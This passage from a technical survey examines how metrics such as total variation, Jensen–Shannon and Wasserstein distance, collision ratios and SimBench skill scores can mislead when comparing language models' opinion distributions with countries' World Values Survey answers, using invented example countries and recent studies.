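| LLaMA → Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

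Shuffling increased the distance for every model and all three countries, by between 0.04 and 0.17, so the models' answers matched people's answers in more than their spread. But much of the similarity remained after shuffling. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, similarity to the United States fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Sorensen and colleagues concluded that entropy accounts for some of the similarity and that there might also be a real effect, which needed more research.

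The base models' answers were closer to people's than the post-trained models' answers were in all 18 comparisons across the three countries, though Sorensen and colleagues were unsure whether the two GPT-3 models were a true pair of base and post-trained versions. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison on Mistral 7B and found the same result for the United States and Japan.

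But the base models' advantage seems to come from how evenly they spread their answers, rather than from sharing people's opinions. After shuffling, the gap between the base and post-trained versions in the table is at least as large as before. For Llama 2 13B, the gap is 0.16 before and after. Base models spread their answers more evenly than people do, while most of the post-trained models spread them less evenly.

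The increase after shuffling combines shared opinion with letter bias, because the five prompts varied the example answers but not the order of the survey question's own options. If people often choose the first option on a question, a model biased towards "A" will resemble them by accident, and shuffling will remove that resemblance too. Applying the shuffling test to answers averaged over all option orders would separate shared opinion from letter bias.

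The comparison between countries is the most useful one for rankings. All the base models except Gemma were closer to the United States than to Japan, by 0.02 to 0.04. After shuffling, the two distances were equal for every base model, so entropy doesn't explain why these models were closer to one country than the other. But this pair could hardly have shown an entropy effect, because Americans' and Japanese people's answers have nearly the same average entropy (0.99 and 0.96). The shuffling test did not cover countries whose entropies differ widely, which matter most for the claim of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

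Model M is an example of what such a test could reveal. The shared departure from uniform averages to zero over all possible shuffles, so only the model's and the country's own distances from uniform remain.

| Squared distance from Model M | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after shuffling | 0.215 | 0.496 | 0.370 |
| Actual | 0.185 | 0.322 | 0.530 |
| Reduction due to content | 0.030 | 0.174 | −0.160 |

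Country X is closest to Model M in both of the first two rows, mostly because Country X's answers are spread so evenly across the options. Model M's answers are much closer to Country Y's than shuffled answers would be, and further from Country Z's. The actual distances alone don't show that Model M's leanings match Country Y's most closely.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The original result covers models up to Llama 3 and GPT-4. Later studies have tested parts of it, and whether it holds depends on the kind of model and how researchers obtain its answer distribution.

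*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the answers of described groups on 20 datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA. A score of 0 means the prediction was no better than a uniform answer, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so its error was about 59% of a uniform answer's. Ten models scored below 0. The best base models, using letter probabilities, scored between 12 and 16, only slightly better than uniform.

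A model can score near 0 by answering almost uniformly, but also by being confident and wrong. Hu and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of error when they compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more even, with a correlation of −0.942, and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Above that, the base models did better. We would expect this pattern if base models spread their answers too widely and post-trained models concentrate them too much.

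*Emulate or Estimate?* gives the best recent evidence on whether base models really produce nothing more than an even spread of answers. It used 59 four-option questions on economics from Pew's American Trends Panel. Base models answered as interview participants, in their own words and without seeing the options, and another model sorted their replies into the options. The prompt contained no option letters, so A-bias was impossible. The distances below are from Americans' answers when the prompt didn't describe the respondent. Wasserstein distance is measured in steps along the scale and isn't normalised.

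| | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform answer | 0.251 | 0.547 |
| Three base models, own words | 0.236–0.253 | 0.386–0.398 |
| Three post-trained models, own words | 0.290–0.447 | 0.426–0.648 |
| Same post-trained models, stated percentages | 0.170–0.193 | 0.335–0.407 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stated percentages | 0.130 | 0.245 |

The base models look no better than a uniform answer when scored by total variation, but they are clearly better by Wasserstein distance, because their wrong answers tend to be near the right option. They also reproduced some of the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, which a model could not do if its answers did not depend on the prompt.

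The same paper read letter probabilities from Qwen3 models. The error of the 14-billion-parameter base model rose to nearly that of a uniform answer, possibly because of position bias. The model did much better when it answered in its own words. Some of the uniformity in the census experiment may therefore come from the multiple-choice format and not from a lack of relevant knowledge. This doesn't make country rankings based on letter probabilities reliable, but it weakens any claim that base models' answers are uniform in general.

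Post-trained models from 2026 often give the same answer when researchers repeat a prompt, so a near-uniform distribution describes them poorly. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, ten commercial models answered each European Social Survey question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 76.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 53.8% and DeepSeek V4 on 15.1%.

The original concern returns in a milder form when models state percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, these stated answers had normalised entropies of around 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the average country, so they were flatter but still far from uniform. A four-option answer with 55% on one option and 15% on each of the others has about the same entropy. Such answers can clearly favour one option, but countries with even answers still have an advantage in the scoring.

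*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) suggests that stated percentages contain real information about WVS respondents. When models predicted distributions for groups of people, their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was about 0.037 to 0.046, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave single answers. A low divergence doesn't by itself show that a model did better than a uniform answer, which has a divergence of only 0.004 from Country X. But a uniform answer's divergence would be 0.10 from Country S and 0.11 from Country T, whose entropies are closer to the average country's, so the models probably did better than uniform. These invented countries are only a rough guide to the WVS, though.

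None of these studies repeats the decisive part of the original work, which plotted each country's similarity to a model against that country's entropy after averaging over option orders. Liu and colleagues' 2025 study of the WVS comes closest, but it compared the models with the average human, not with a uniform answer. It is still unknown whether Chile and Slovakia rank high partly because their people give unusually even answers, but the published WVS data would be enough to find out.

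## What happens when the model concentrates on one answer

A model can also fail by giving nearly all its probability to one option. Recording only the model's most likely answer has the same effect. A country's score then depends on very little about the country. Under two of the main distance measures, it depends only on the share of people there who chose the model's option.

### What each distance becomes

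Suppose the model always chooses option $k$, and $c_k$ is the share of a country's respondents who also chose it. The model's share is too high by $1-c_k$ on that option and too low by the same total on the others. Half the sum of these gaps is the total variation distance:

$$TV = 1 - c_k$$

The similarity is one minus this distance, so it equals $c_k$. Its average over a survey is the average share of people in the country who gave the model's answer.

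For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions is $(1+c_k)/2$ on option $k$ and half the country's share on every other option. The country's share of each other option is therefore exactly twice the average, so it doesn't matter how the remaining respondents divide among those options. With logarithms to base 2, the terms add up to

$$JSD = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+c_k)\log_2(1+c_k) - c_k\log_2 c_k\big]$$

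When the model puts all its probability on one answer, the Jensen–Shannon distance falls steadily from 1 if nobody in a country chose that answer to 0 if everybody did. Total variation also falls steadily, so the two measures always rank countries in the same order on a single question. Averages over several questions can produce different rankings. Suppose that in one country, half the people chose the model's answer on each of two questions. In another, everybody chose it on the first question and nobody did on the second. Total variation gives both countries a similarity of 0.50, while the 2023 score, which uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, gives the first country 0.44 and the second 0.50.

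The Wasserstein distance still depends on the whole country distribution. Every respondent has to move to option $k$, so the distance is the average number of steps between the respondents and that option, as a fraction of the scale:

$$W = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,|i-k|$$

| Model's only answer | Distance | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree strongly" | Total variation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Y |
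| | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Y |
| | Normalised Wasserstein | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Y |
| "Agree" | Total variation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 | X |
| | Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 | X |
| | Normalised Wasserstein | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.47 | Y |

If the model always answers "agree strongly", Country Y is closest by all three measures. If it always answers "agree", Country X is closest by total variation and Jensen–Shannon, because 25% of its people chose that option compared with 20% in Country Y. But Country Y is closest by Wasserstein distance, because most of its people chose an option only one step away from "agree". If the model always answers "disagree strongly", Country Z is closest by all three measures.

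Model M's full distribution is closest to Country Y by the 2023 score, but its most likely answer, "agree", is closest to Country X. A researcher who recorded one answer at a temperature of 0 instead of reading the letter probabilities would therefore match the model to Country X.

Concentration can also reverse the advantage that evenly divided countries have with a uniform model. "Agree strongly" is the most popular option in Countries X and Y and ties for first in Z. By total variation, a model that always gives this answer is closest to Y, then Z, then X, which is also the order from least to most evenly divided. But if the model's answer is unpopular everywhere, an evenly divided country tends to do better, because more of its people choose unpopular options. For example, 25% of people in Country X choose "disagree", compared with 7% in Y and 5% in Z. Higher entropy can therefore go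 with either higher or lower similarity, depending on how often the model picks popular answers.

### A good democracy or a strong economy

The 2023 model came close to putting all its probability on one answer when the choice was between a good democracy and a strong economy, giving "a strong economy" only 1.35%. Durmus and colleagues report that 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose a strong economy.

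If we assume that all the remaining answers, from both the model and people, were for a good democracy, the 2023 score on this question would be 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia. This ranking makes sense because the shares of people who chose democracy fall in the same order (59%, 51% and 17%).

The sizes of the scores are harder to defend. A model that gave both options 50% would score 0.99 with Turkey, 0.92 with the United States and 0.70 with Russia. It would have expressed no opinion, yet all three scores would be higher than those of a model that sided with the majority of Americans.

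Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than models trained only to predict text. Naming a country in the prompt doesn't necessarily fix this. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5% when the prompt named Russia, though 42.1% of Russian respondents had chosen it.

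### How much spread post-training removes

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured this concentration at successive stages of training. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from wave 7 of the WVS, covering 12 countries and six questions. For each pair, the model read a description of about 60 words, including the respondent's age, country, religion and how traditional their values were. It then had to give that person's answer as a single number.

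For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by the standard deviation of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people's answers vary as much as the real people's, and a ratio of 0 means the simulated people all give the same answer.

The main comparison follows one base model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe. Ziaei then trained the version from the preference stage on 100,000 real WVS answers to 15 other questions. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

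| Version | Exact answers | Spread kept | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After the final stage | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference stage plus WVS training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses to requests, halved the spread of the model's answers while raising accuracy by less than one percentage point. The base model's answers were more spread out than people's, so some of the lost spread was probably noise. Still, the base model's answers had the smallest Wasserstein distance from people's of all 16 models in the study. Sorensen and colleagues also found that base models came closer to people than their post-trained versions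 did.

The loss of spread also varied by country. The base model showed no gap between Western countries and the others, but a large gap appeared at the first stage of post-training. After the WVS training, the model kept 0.87 of the spread in Great Britain, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria.

Accuracy doesn't show this problem because a model can score well by concentrating on the most common answer. Giving the most common answer to each question, whoever the respondent is, would be right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Giving each country's most common answer would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model Ziaei tested, even though everyone in a country would get the same answer to a given question. The model trained on the WVS was more accurate for the non-Western countries (59.5%) than for the Western ones (55.8%), but its answer distributions were further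 from the real ones for the non-Western countries, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.65 steps along the scale, compared with 0.40 for the Western ones.

Ziaei tried to fix this by training a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to bring its distribution of answers closer to each country's. The reward for each answer was proportional to how common that answer was in the respondent's country. But this reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, and the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

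The most extreme case was a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, answered on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). The Tulu model trained on the WVS answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries with data. Respondents' average answer was 2.23 in Nigeria, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 3.44 in Kenya. When a model gives only an answer at one end of the scale, the Wasserstein distance depends only on the country's average answer. The normalised distances are therefore 0.14 for Nigeria, 0.15 for Bangladesh and 0.27 for Kenya.

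#### How much spread to expect

A model that gives one best guess per person shouldn't be expected to keep all of the spread in answers, because people who fit the same description often answer differently. Ziaei estimated that predicting the average answer for each description would keep only 0.31 of the spread. The model trained on the WVS kept more than the estimate for that country in nine of the 12 countries, but less in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

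Ziaei concludes that in those three countries the model ignored differences that the descriptions could have predicted. That may be right, but a very accurate model could also fall below the estimate. The best way to get exact matches is to predict the most common answer, not the average one, and the most common answer can be the same for every description even when the averages differ.

Ordinary statistical methods lose spread too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted people's answers to 14 questions in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey from their answers to 28 others. Three language models kept between 0.67 and 0.85 of the spread. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method trained on the survey itself, kept 0.72, and a simpler statistical model that used only demographic details kept 0.38. So some of this apparent flaw in language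 models comes from asking for one best guess per person.

### When training restores the spread

A study of smaller models reached a more hopeful result. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured concentration by the probability that two answers drawn independently from the same distribution are identical. They call this a *collision*. The collision ratio compares the model with people:

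$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more concentrated than people's, which is *mode collapse*. A ratio below 1 means they are too spread out. Model M's collision probability is 0.460, compared with 0.255 for Country X and 0.536 for Country Y, so its ratio is 1.80 for X and 0.86 for Y. Whether the same answers count as collapsed therefore depends on the country they are compared with.

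Skobelev and colleagues tested four post-trained models with two to four billion parameters on three surveys. For the WVS, they used 53 questions and 22 countries. They divided respondents into groups by country, survey year, type of area, age, sex and education, and kept groups with at least 60 answers to a question. They gave the models a description of each group and took the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

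Three of the four models were collapsed on all three surveys. On the WVS, their median ratios were 2.02, 2.42 and 2.92, while the fourth model's was 1.04. The researchers then trained every model to predict real respondents' answers, with training sets ranging from about a dozen examples to 1.46 million on the WVS. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make a model's ratio worse. For instance, the fourth model's ratio on the WVS rose from 1.04 to as much as 1.39 before it came back down.

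A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the model gives the right answers, because collisions, like entropy, don't depend on which options are popular. The total variation distance, which does depend on this, also fell. Across the four models and three surveys, its median was between 0.32 and 0.76 before training and between 0.06 and 0.11 after training on all the data. The final medians were higher, between 0.19 and 0.28, against respondents not used in training. These comparisons involved very few people per group, and chance alone makes the distance larger in small samples.

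Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong a model's diversity can be:

$$|C(\text{people}) - C(\text{model})| \le \sqrt{KL(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

The divergence uses the natural logarithm. As the model's distribution approaches people's, the right side goes to zero, so the difference in collision probabilities must too. Concentration is therefore not inherent to language models, provided that training brings their distributions close to people's.

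### Why the two studies differ

Skobelev and colleagues trained models to imitate people's answers, with a penalty for errors that is lowest when the probability the model gives each answer equals the share of people who gave it. Ziaei's Tulu model learned from pairs of answers to the same question, one from the respondent and a different one from someone else. Training raised the probability of the respondent's answer relative to the other, a method called *direct preference optimisation*.

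An appendix by Skobelev and colleagues explains why more data may not help with this second kind of training. In theory, it leads to the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is the reward that the preferences imply, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Ziaei used, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 7.4. The formula does not guarantee that the model's distribution of answers will match people's, however much data there is. Skobelev and colleagues did not test this kind of training.

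The training method can't be the whole explanation, because Ziaei also tried imitation, and Qwen 3.5 9B kept 0.73 of the spread before training on people's answers and 0.68 after. One likely reason the results differ is that Ziaei tested models on questions left out of training, while Skobelev and colleagues tested them on questions used in training. A model can learn how a group divides on one question without learning how it would divide on another.

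The measured spread also depends on how the researchers recorded the answers. Ziaei took the most likely answer for each person. If a model gave one option 51% and another 49% for every description, this method would record no spread, whereas Skobelev and colleagues' method would record an almost even split. To check for this, Ziaei drew answers at random, at temperatures up to 1, from the two models trained on preference pairs. Only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers changed, and its ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51, so its probabilities were concentrated. Ziaei did not run this check on the model trained by imitation, which might have had some spread that the method missed.

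The two measures of spread can give opposite results for the same answers. Model M's standard deviation is 0.80 times Country Y's, so it looks too concentrated, but by collision ratio it is slightly too diverse. This happens because Model M divides its answers between neighbouring options, while Country Y has a few people at the far end of the scale, who raise the standard deviation but barely affect the chance of a collision.

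The studies suggest that training a model on a survey's own questions can teach it how people's answers are distributed, but that this may not carry over to new questions. Such training does little to make the country score more useful. Researchers usually want to know which country an existing model resembles, and a model trained on a country's answers will resemble that country because of the training.

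Changing the prompt needs no extra training, but it can make the model's answers more spread out than people's. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a percentage for each option and then drew each person's answer from those percentages. The spread of the model's answers rose from 0.61 to 1.34 times that of people's answers. The Wasserstein distance improved only from 0.63 to 0.57 steps, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. On a question about the importance of family, where people largely agree, the model's answers had twice the spread of people's.

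### Answers in the middle of the scale

A model that keeps giving the same kind of answer can score well if that answer is moderate. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* used only the most common of each model's 20 answers to a European Social Survey question. This discarded about 5% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and about a quarter of those from DeepSeek V4.

The study compares the model with one respondent at a time. The similarity on a question is

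$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where $a$ is the position of an answer on the scale and $R$ is the number of options. A country's score is the average over its respondents and the questions. For a model with one answer per question, this is one minus the Wasserstein distance derived above, except that the study divides by the number of options and not by the number of steps between them.

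Comparing a model with one respondent at a time favors models that concentrate on one answer, much as accuracy does. If a model reproduced Country X's distribution perfectly, the average similarity between a random answer from the model and a random respondent's answer would be 0.59 (dividing the distance between answers by the number of steps in the scale). A model that always answered "agree", the median answer in Country X, would score 0.68. For any country, the highest score goes to a model that always gives the median answer. A measure that compared whole distributions would give the model that matched the country perfectly a score of 1.

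The midpoint of the scale is a particularly safe answer because no answer is more than half the scale away from it. Its similarity score never falls below 0.5, while a model that chooses one end of the scale can score 0 with people at the other end. The table uses the invented countries and places the midpoint halfway between "agree" and "disagree".

| Model's only answer | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
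|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree strongly" | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| "Disagree strongly" | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

A model that always picks the midpoint gets a moderate score for every country. Its score is higher for countries whose people answer closer to the middle, whichever side they are on. Even a model that picks options at random scores higher with moderate respondents. On a four-point scale, its average similarity is 0.67 with people who chose either middle option and 0.50 with people who chose either end.

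In the European study, the models that tended to answer at the midpoint were among the three highest scorers. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.745, Mistral Large 0.708, Claude Opus 4.6 0.703 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.699, while the other six scored between 0.581 and 0.611. The main text identifies the midpoint-favouring models as Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, but the appendix lists Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Their high scores may therefore come as much from cautious answers as from views that Europeans share.

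Differences between countries are indirect evidence of which Claude model was more cautious. A model that answers near the midpoint should have similar scores everywhere, as in the table above. The standard deviation of the country scores was smallest for Mistral Large (0.017) and Opus 4.7 (0.021), and largest for Opus 4.6 (0.032). This fits the main text better than the appendix.

The study also scored a hypothetical model that always picks the exact centre of the scale. That answer favours neither side, so the model's scores can differ between social groups only because some groups answer more strongly than others. It did match some groups better than others, but not in the same pattern as the real models. The study concludes that how strongly people answer doesn't explain its main findings, though it may contribute to some of them.

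The paper breaks down the midpoint model's results by social characteristics such as age, income and religion, but not by country. The evidence on countries comes from comparing each model's scores with how extreme people's answers were. Only Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large scored clearly lower with people who gave more extreme answers. The ranking from Sweden down to Bulgaria averages all ten models, so these two are unlikely to have produced most of it. But the gap between first and last place is only 0.09, so the midpoint model's score for each country would be worth calculating, which the public survey data makes possible.

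## Correcting scores for uniform, average and chance answers

A model that always picks the midpoint of the scale, or spreads its answers evenly, still gets a respectable similarity score with many countries. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much better a model does than an answer with no opinion or knowledge behind it. They choose a *floor*, which is the distance that such an empty answer would have from the country, and a *ceiling*, which is the smallest distance a very good model could be expected to reach. The corrected score is the model's gain over the floor divided by the gain available:

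$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{d_{\text{floor}} - d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{floor}} - d_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

A score of 0 means the model did only as well as the floor (the empty answer), 1 means it reached the ceiling, and a negative score means it did worse than the floor. Weather forecasters grade their forecasts the same way and call the result a skill score. If the ceiling is a perfect match, its distance is 0 and the formula becomes $1 - d_{\text{model}}/d_{\text{floor}}$.

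### Model M with a uniform floor

The simplest floor is a uniform answer. With total variation distance and a perfect match as the ceiling, Model M's corrected scores are:

| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M's distance | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Uniform answer's distance | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score | −6.0 | 0.04 | −0.5 |

Country X is closest to Model M by raw total variation, but after the correction it ranks last and Country Y ranks first. The new ranking seems right, since Model M and Country Y agree with the statement equally often. But Country Y's score is only 0.04, so Model M is barely closer to Country Y than a model with no opinion would be.

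The score of −6.0 for Country X is less reliable. Its people are so evenly divided that a uniform answer is only 0.05 away, and dividing by 0.05 multiplies every error by 20. If Country X's shares changed slightly to (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24), the score would be −38. If they were exactly equal, the formula would divide by zero. Even if a country's people were split exactly evenly over four options, a random sample of 1,000 would on average be about 0.02 from uniform, so a very small denominator may be almost entirely sampling error. Building the model's distribution from only a few runs lowers the score further, because it inflates the model's distance but not the denominator. With five runs, Model M's expected score for Country X falls to about −8.2.

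One such question can also offset the scores on many others. A country that scores −6 on one question and 0.5 on twelve others averages 0.

There are several ways to avoid the tiny denominator, and they don't give the same ranking. The first is to divide every country's distance by the same number, such as the three countries' average distance from uniform (0.30). Model M's scores are then −0.17 for X, −0.43 for Y and −1.00 for Z. These scores are reasonable, but the countries are back in their original order, because dividing every distance by the same number can't change how they rank. Country X therefore keeps the advantage that the correction was supposed to remove.

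Another way is to take the country's own floor and subtract the model's distance, without dividing. The gains are −0.30 for X, 0.02 for Y and −0.20 for Z, so Y still comes first and X last. But the gain can never be large for an evenly divided country. A model that answered exactly as Country X does would gain 0.05 with both X and Y, even though it matches X perfectly and is 0.40 away from Y.

A better compromise is probably to add up a country's distances over all the questions before dividing. Suppose a uniform answer is 0.05 from a country on one question and 0.45 on another, and the model's distances are 0.35 and 0.15. The two corrected scores, −6.0 and 0.67, average −2.67. Dividing the total distances gives 1 − 0.50/0.50, or 0, which is a fairer summary of one bad answer and one good one. Each country keeps its own floor, and the denominator becomes tiny only if a country is evenly divided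 on nearly every question. Even the most evenly divided WVS country, with an average normalised entropy of 0.89, isn't that close to uniform.

### SimBench

The best-known score with a uniform floor is the one in SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform distribution, the basic formula is

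$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

SimBench tests how well models predict the answers of a group described in the prompt, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The 20 datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 cases about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups defined by traits such as age, religion and income. The researchers had post-trained models state percentages, and took base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters.

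Hu and colleagues ran into the zero-denominator problem and solved it by dividing every distance by the same number, the average distance between people's answers and a uniform answer across the whole dataset. This makes easy and hard datasets comparable, but it doesn't correct for differences between countries within a dataset. Ranking the countries in GlobalOpinionQA by SimBench score on the same questions would therefore give the same order as ranking them by raw total variation.

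#### What the scores mean

The 45 models scored between −21.36 and 40.80, and 34 of them scored below 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with about 34.5 each. Larger models generally did better, but more time to reason did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.46 when it could reason before answering. Across the eight models with suitable data, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

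Scores differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The best models scored about 60 on American opinion questions but often did worse than a uniform answer on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training may make models less likely to simulate views that conflict with the goals of that training.

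They also write that the best model's predictions remain closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. The score can't show this because it uses the model's distance from people and the uniform answer's distance from people, but not the distance between the model and the uniform answer. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a yes/no question. Models that predict 62% and 98% both miss by 18 points and score 40, but only the first is closer to uniform than to people. It is 12 points from uniform, while the second is 48 points away.

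Ten models scored below zero, but some of them were closer to people on average than a uniform answer was. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored −0.15, although its average total variation distance was 0.317, compared with 0.348 for the uniform answer. Two small Gemma models also scored below zero despite beating the uniform answer on average distance. This happened because Hu and colleagues divided each model's distance by the uniform answer's distance within each dataset before averaging, so an error of 0.10 lowers the score more on a dataset where a uniform answer is already close to people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance was 0.191, so dividing the overall averages would have given it about 45 instead of 40.80. Both numbers are correct, but the difference of about four points is larger than many of the gaps between models.

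#### Disagreement among people

The correlation of −0.942 between human disagreement and the benefit of post-training is based on averages. The researchers grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers and plotted the average change in score for each group. A relationship between averages looks much tidier than one between single questions. In a separate regression on individual questions and models, entropy, dataset and model together explained only about 17% of the variation in total variation distance.

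Hu and colleagues also tried to divide the overall effect of post-training into two parts. They estimated that it raises the score by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models follow the instructions better, and lowers it by 1.74 points by making their answers less spread out. But they scored base models on letter probabilities and post-trained models on stated percentages, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the answer format. When they scored post-trained models on letter probabilities as well, many fell far below zero. Some of the direct benefit therefore comes from having the models state percentages, which only post-trained models can do reliably.

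#### Newer models

Models from early 2025 have the best scores, and later research has mostly used other measures. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (October 2026), Lee, Perelli and colleagues used SimBench's prompts as baselines but still ran their main experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they reported raw distances.

A stronger model may not score higher. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used models to simulate the participants in 15 studies. Four general models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had errors of between 0.125 and 0.164 in the distribution of answers, and the stronger ones tended to have larger errors. In one study, the three strongest models gave every simulated participant in a condition the same answer. Chiron, a model the researchers had adapted to human behaviour, had an error of 0.076.

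Those models answered as individuals, whereas SimBench asks post-trained models for percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models matched people more closely when they stated percentages. The models' ranking could also change. Centaur-70B, which was trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when it answered as individuals and last when it stated percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* treats these as separate abilities and suggests that post-training makes models better at estimating percentages but worse at answering as individuals. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore do badly in the simulated studies and still score above 40.80 on SimBench.

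### How high a score is possible?

A SimBench score of 100 requires a model to match the survey participants' answers exactly. Even a model that perfectly predicted the whole population's answers would score below 100, because every sample differs from its population by chance. A human ceiling accounts for this sampling error.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, give both a floor and a human ceiling for the same experiment. They trained models on American polls and tested how well the models predicted the answers of 22 groups to questions on new topics. The average normalised Wasserstein distance was 0.178 for a uniform answer, which is the floor, and 0.094 for the best trained model. To find the ceiling, they repeatedly resampled the original respondents and measured how far the new samples were from the original results, which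 gave 0.031. The best model closed 47% of the gap between the floor and a perfect match, and 57% of the gap between the floor and the human ceiling.

The uniform answer is only a reference point, although Suh and colleagues call it an upper bound on the distance. A method that combines several models did worse than the uniform answer, with a distance of 0.285 and a corrected score of −0.60.

The ceiling matters most when comparing groups of different sizes. Suh and colleagues also report how much training improved one model, Llama 2 7B, with its distance before training as the floor:

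| | Before training | After training | Human ceiling | Gap closed, perfect match | Gap closed, human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 37% | 51% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 41% | 44% |

The older group scores higher than the less educated group when the ceiling is a perfect match, but lower when it is the human ceiling. The choice of ceiling could also reverse the order of two countries with very different sample sizes. It should matter less for national surveys, because their samples are large enough to put the human ceiling close to a perfect match.

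#### Splitting the sample in half

Another way to find a human ceiling is to divide a country's respondents into two random halves and measure the distance between them. This is simple, but it makes the ceiling too easy to reach. Each half has only half the respondents, and both halves contain chance errors. If $p$ is the true share for an option and $n$ the number of respondents, the standard error of the full sample's share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, while the standard error of the difference between the halves is

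$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n/2} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n/2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The halves are therefore about twice as far apart as the full sample is from the truth. A very good model could beat the distance between the halves, so a model that only matches it still has room to improve.

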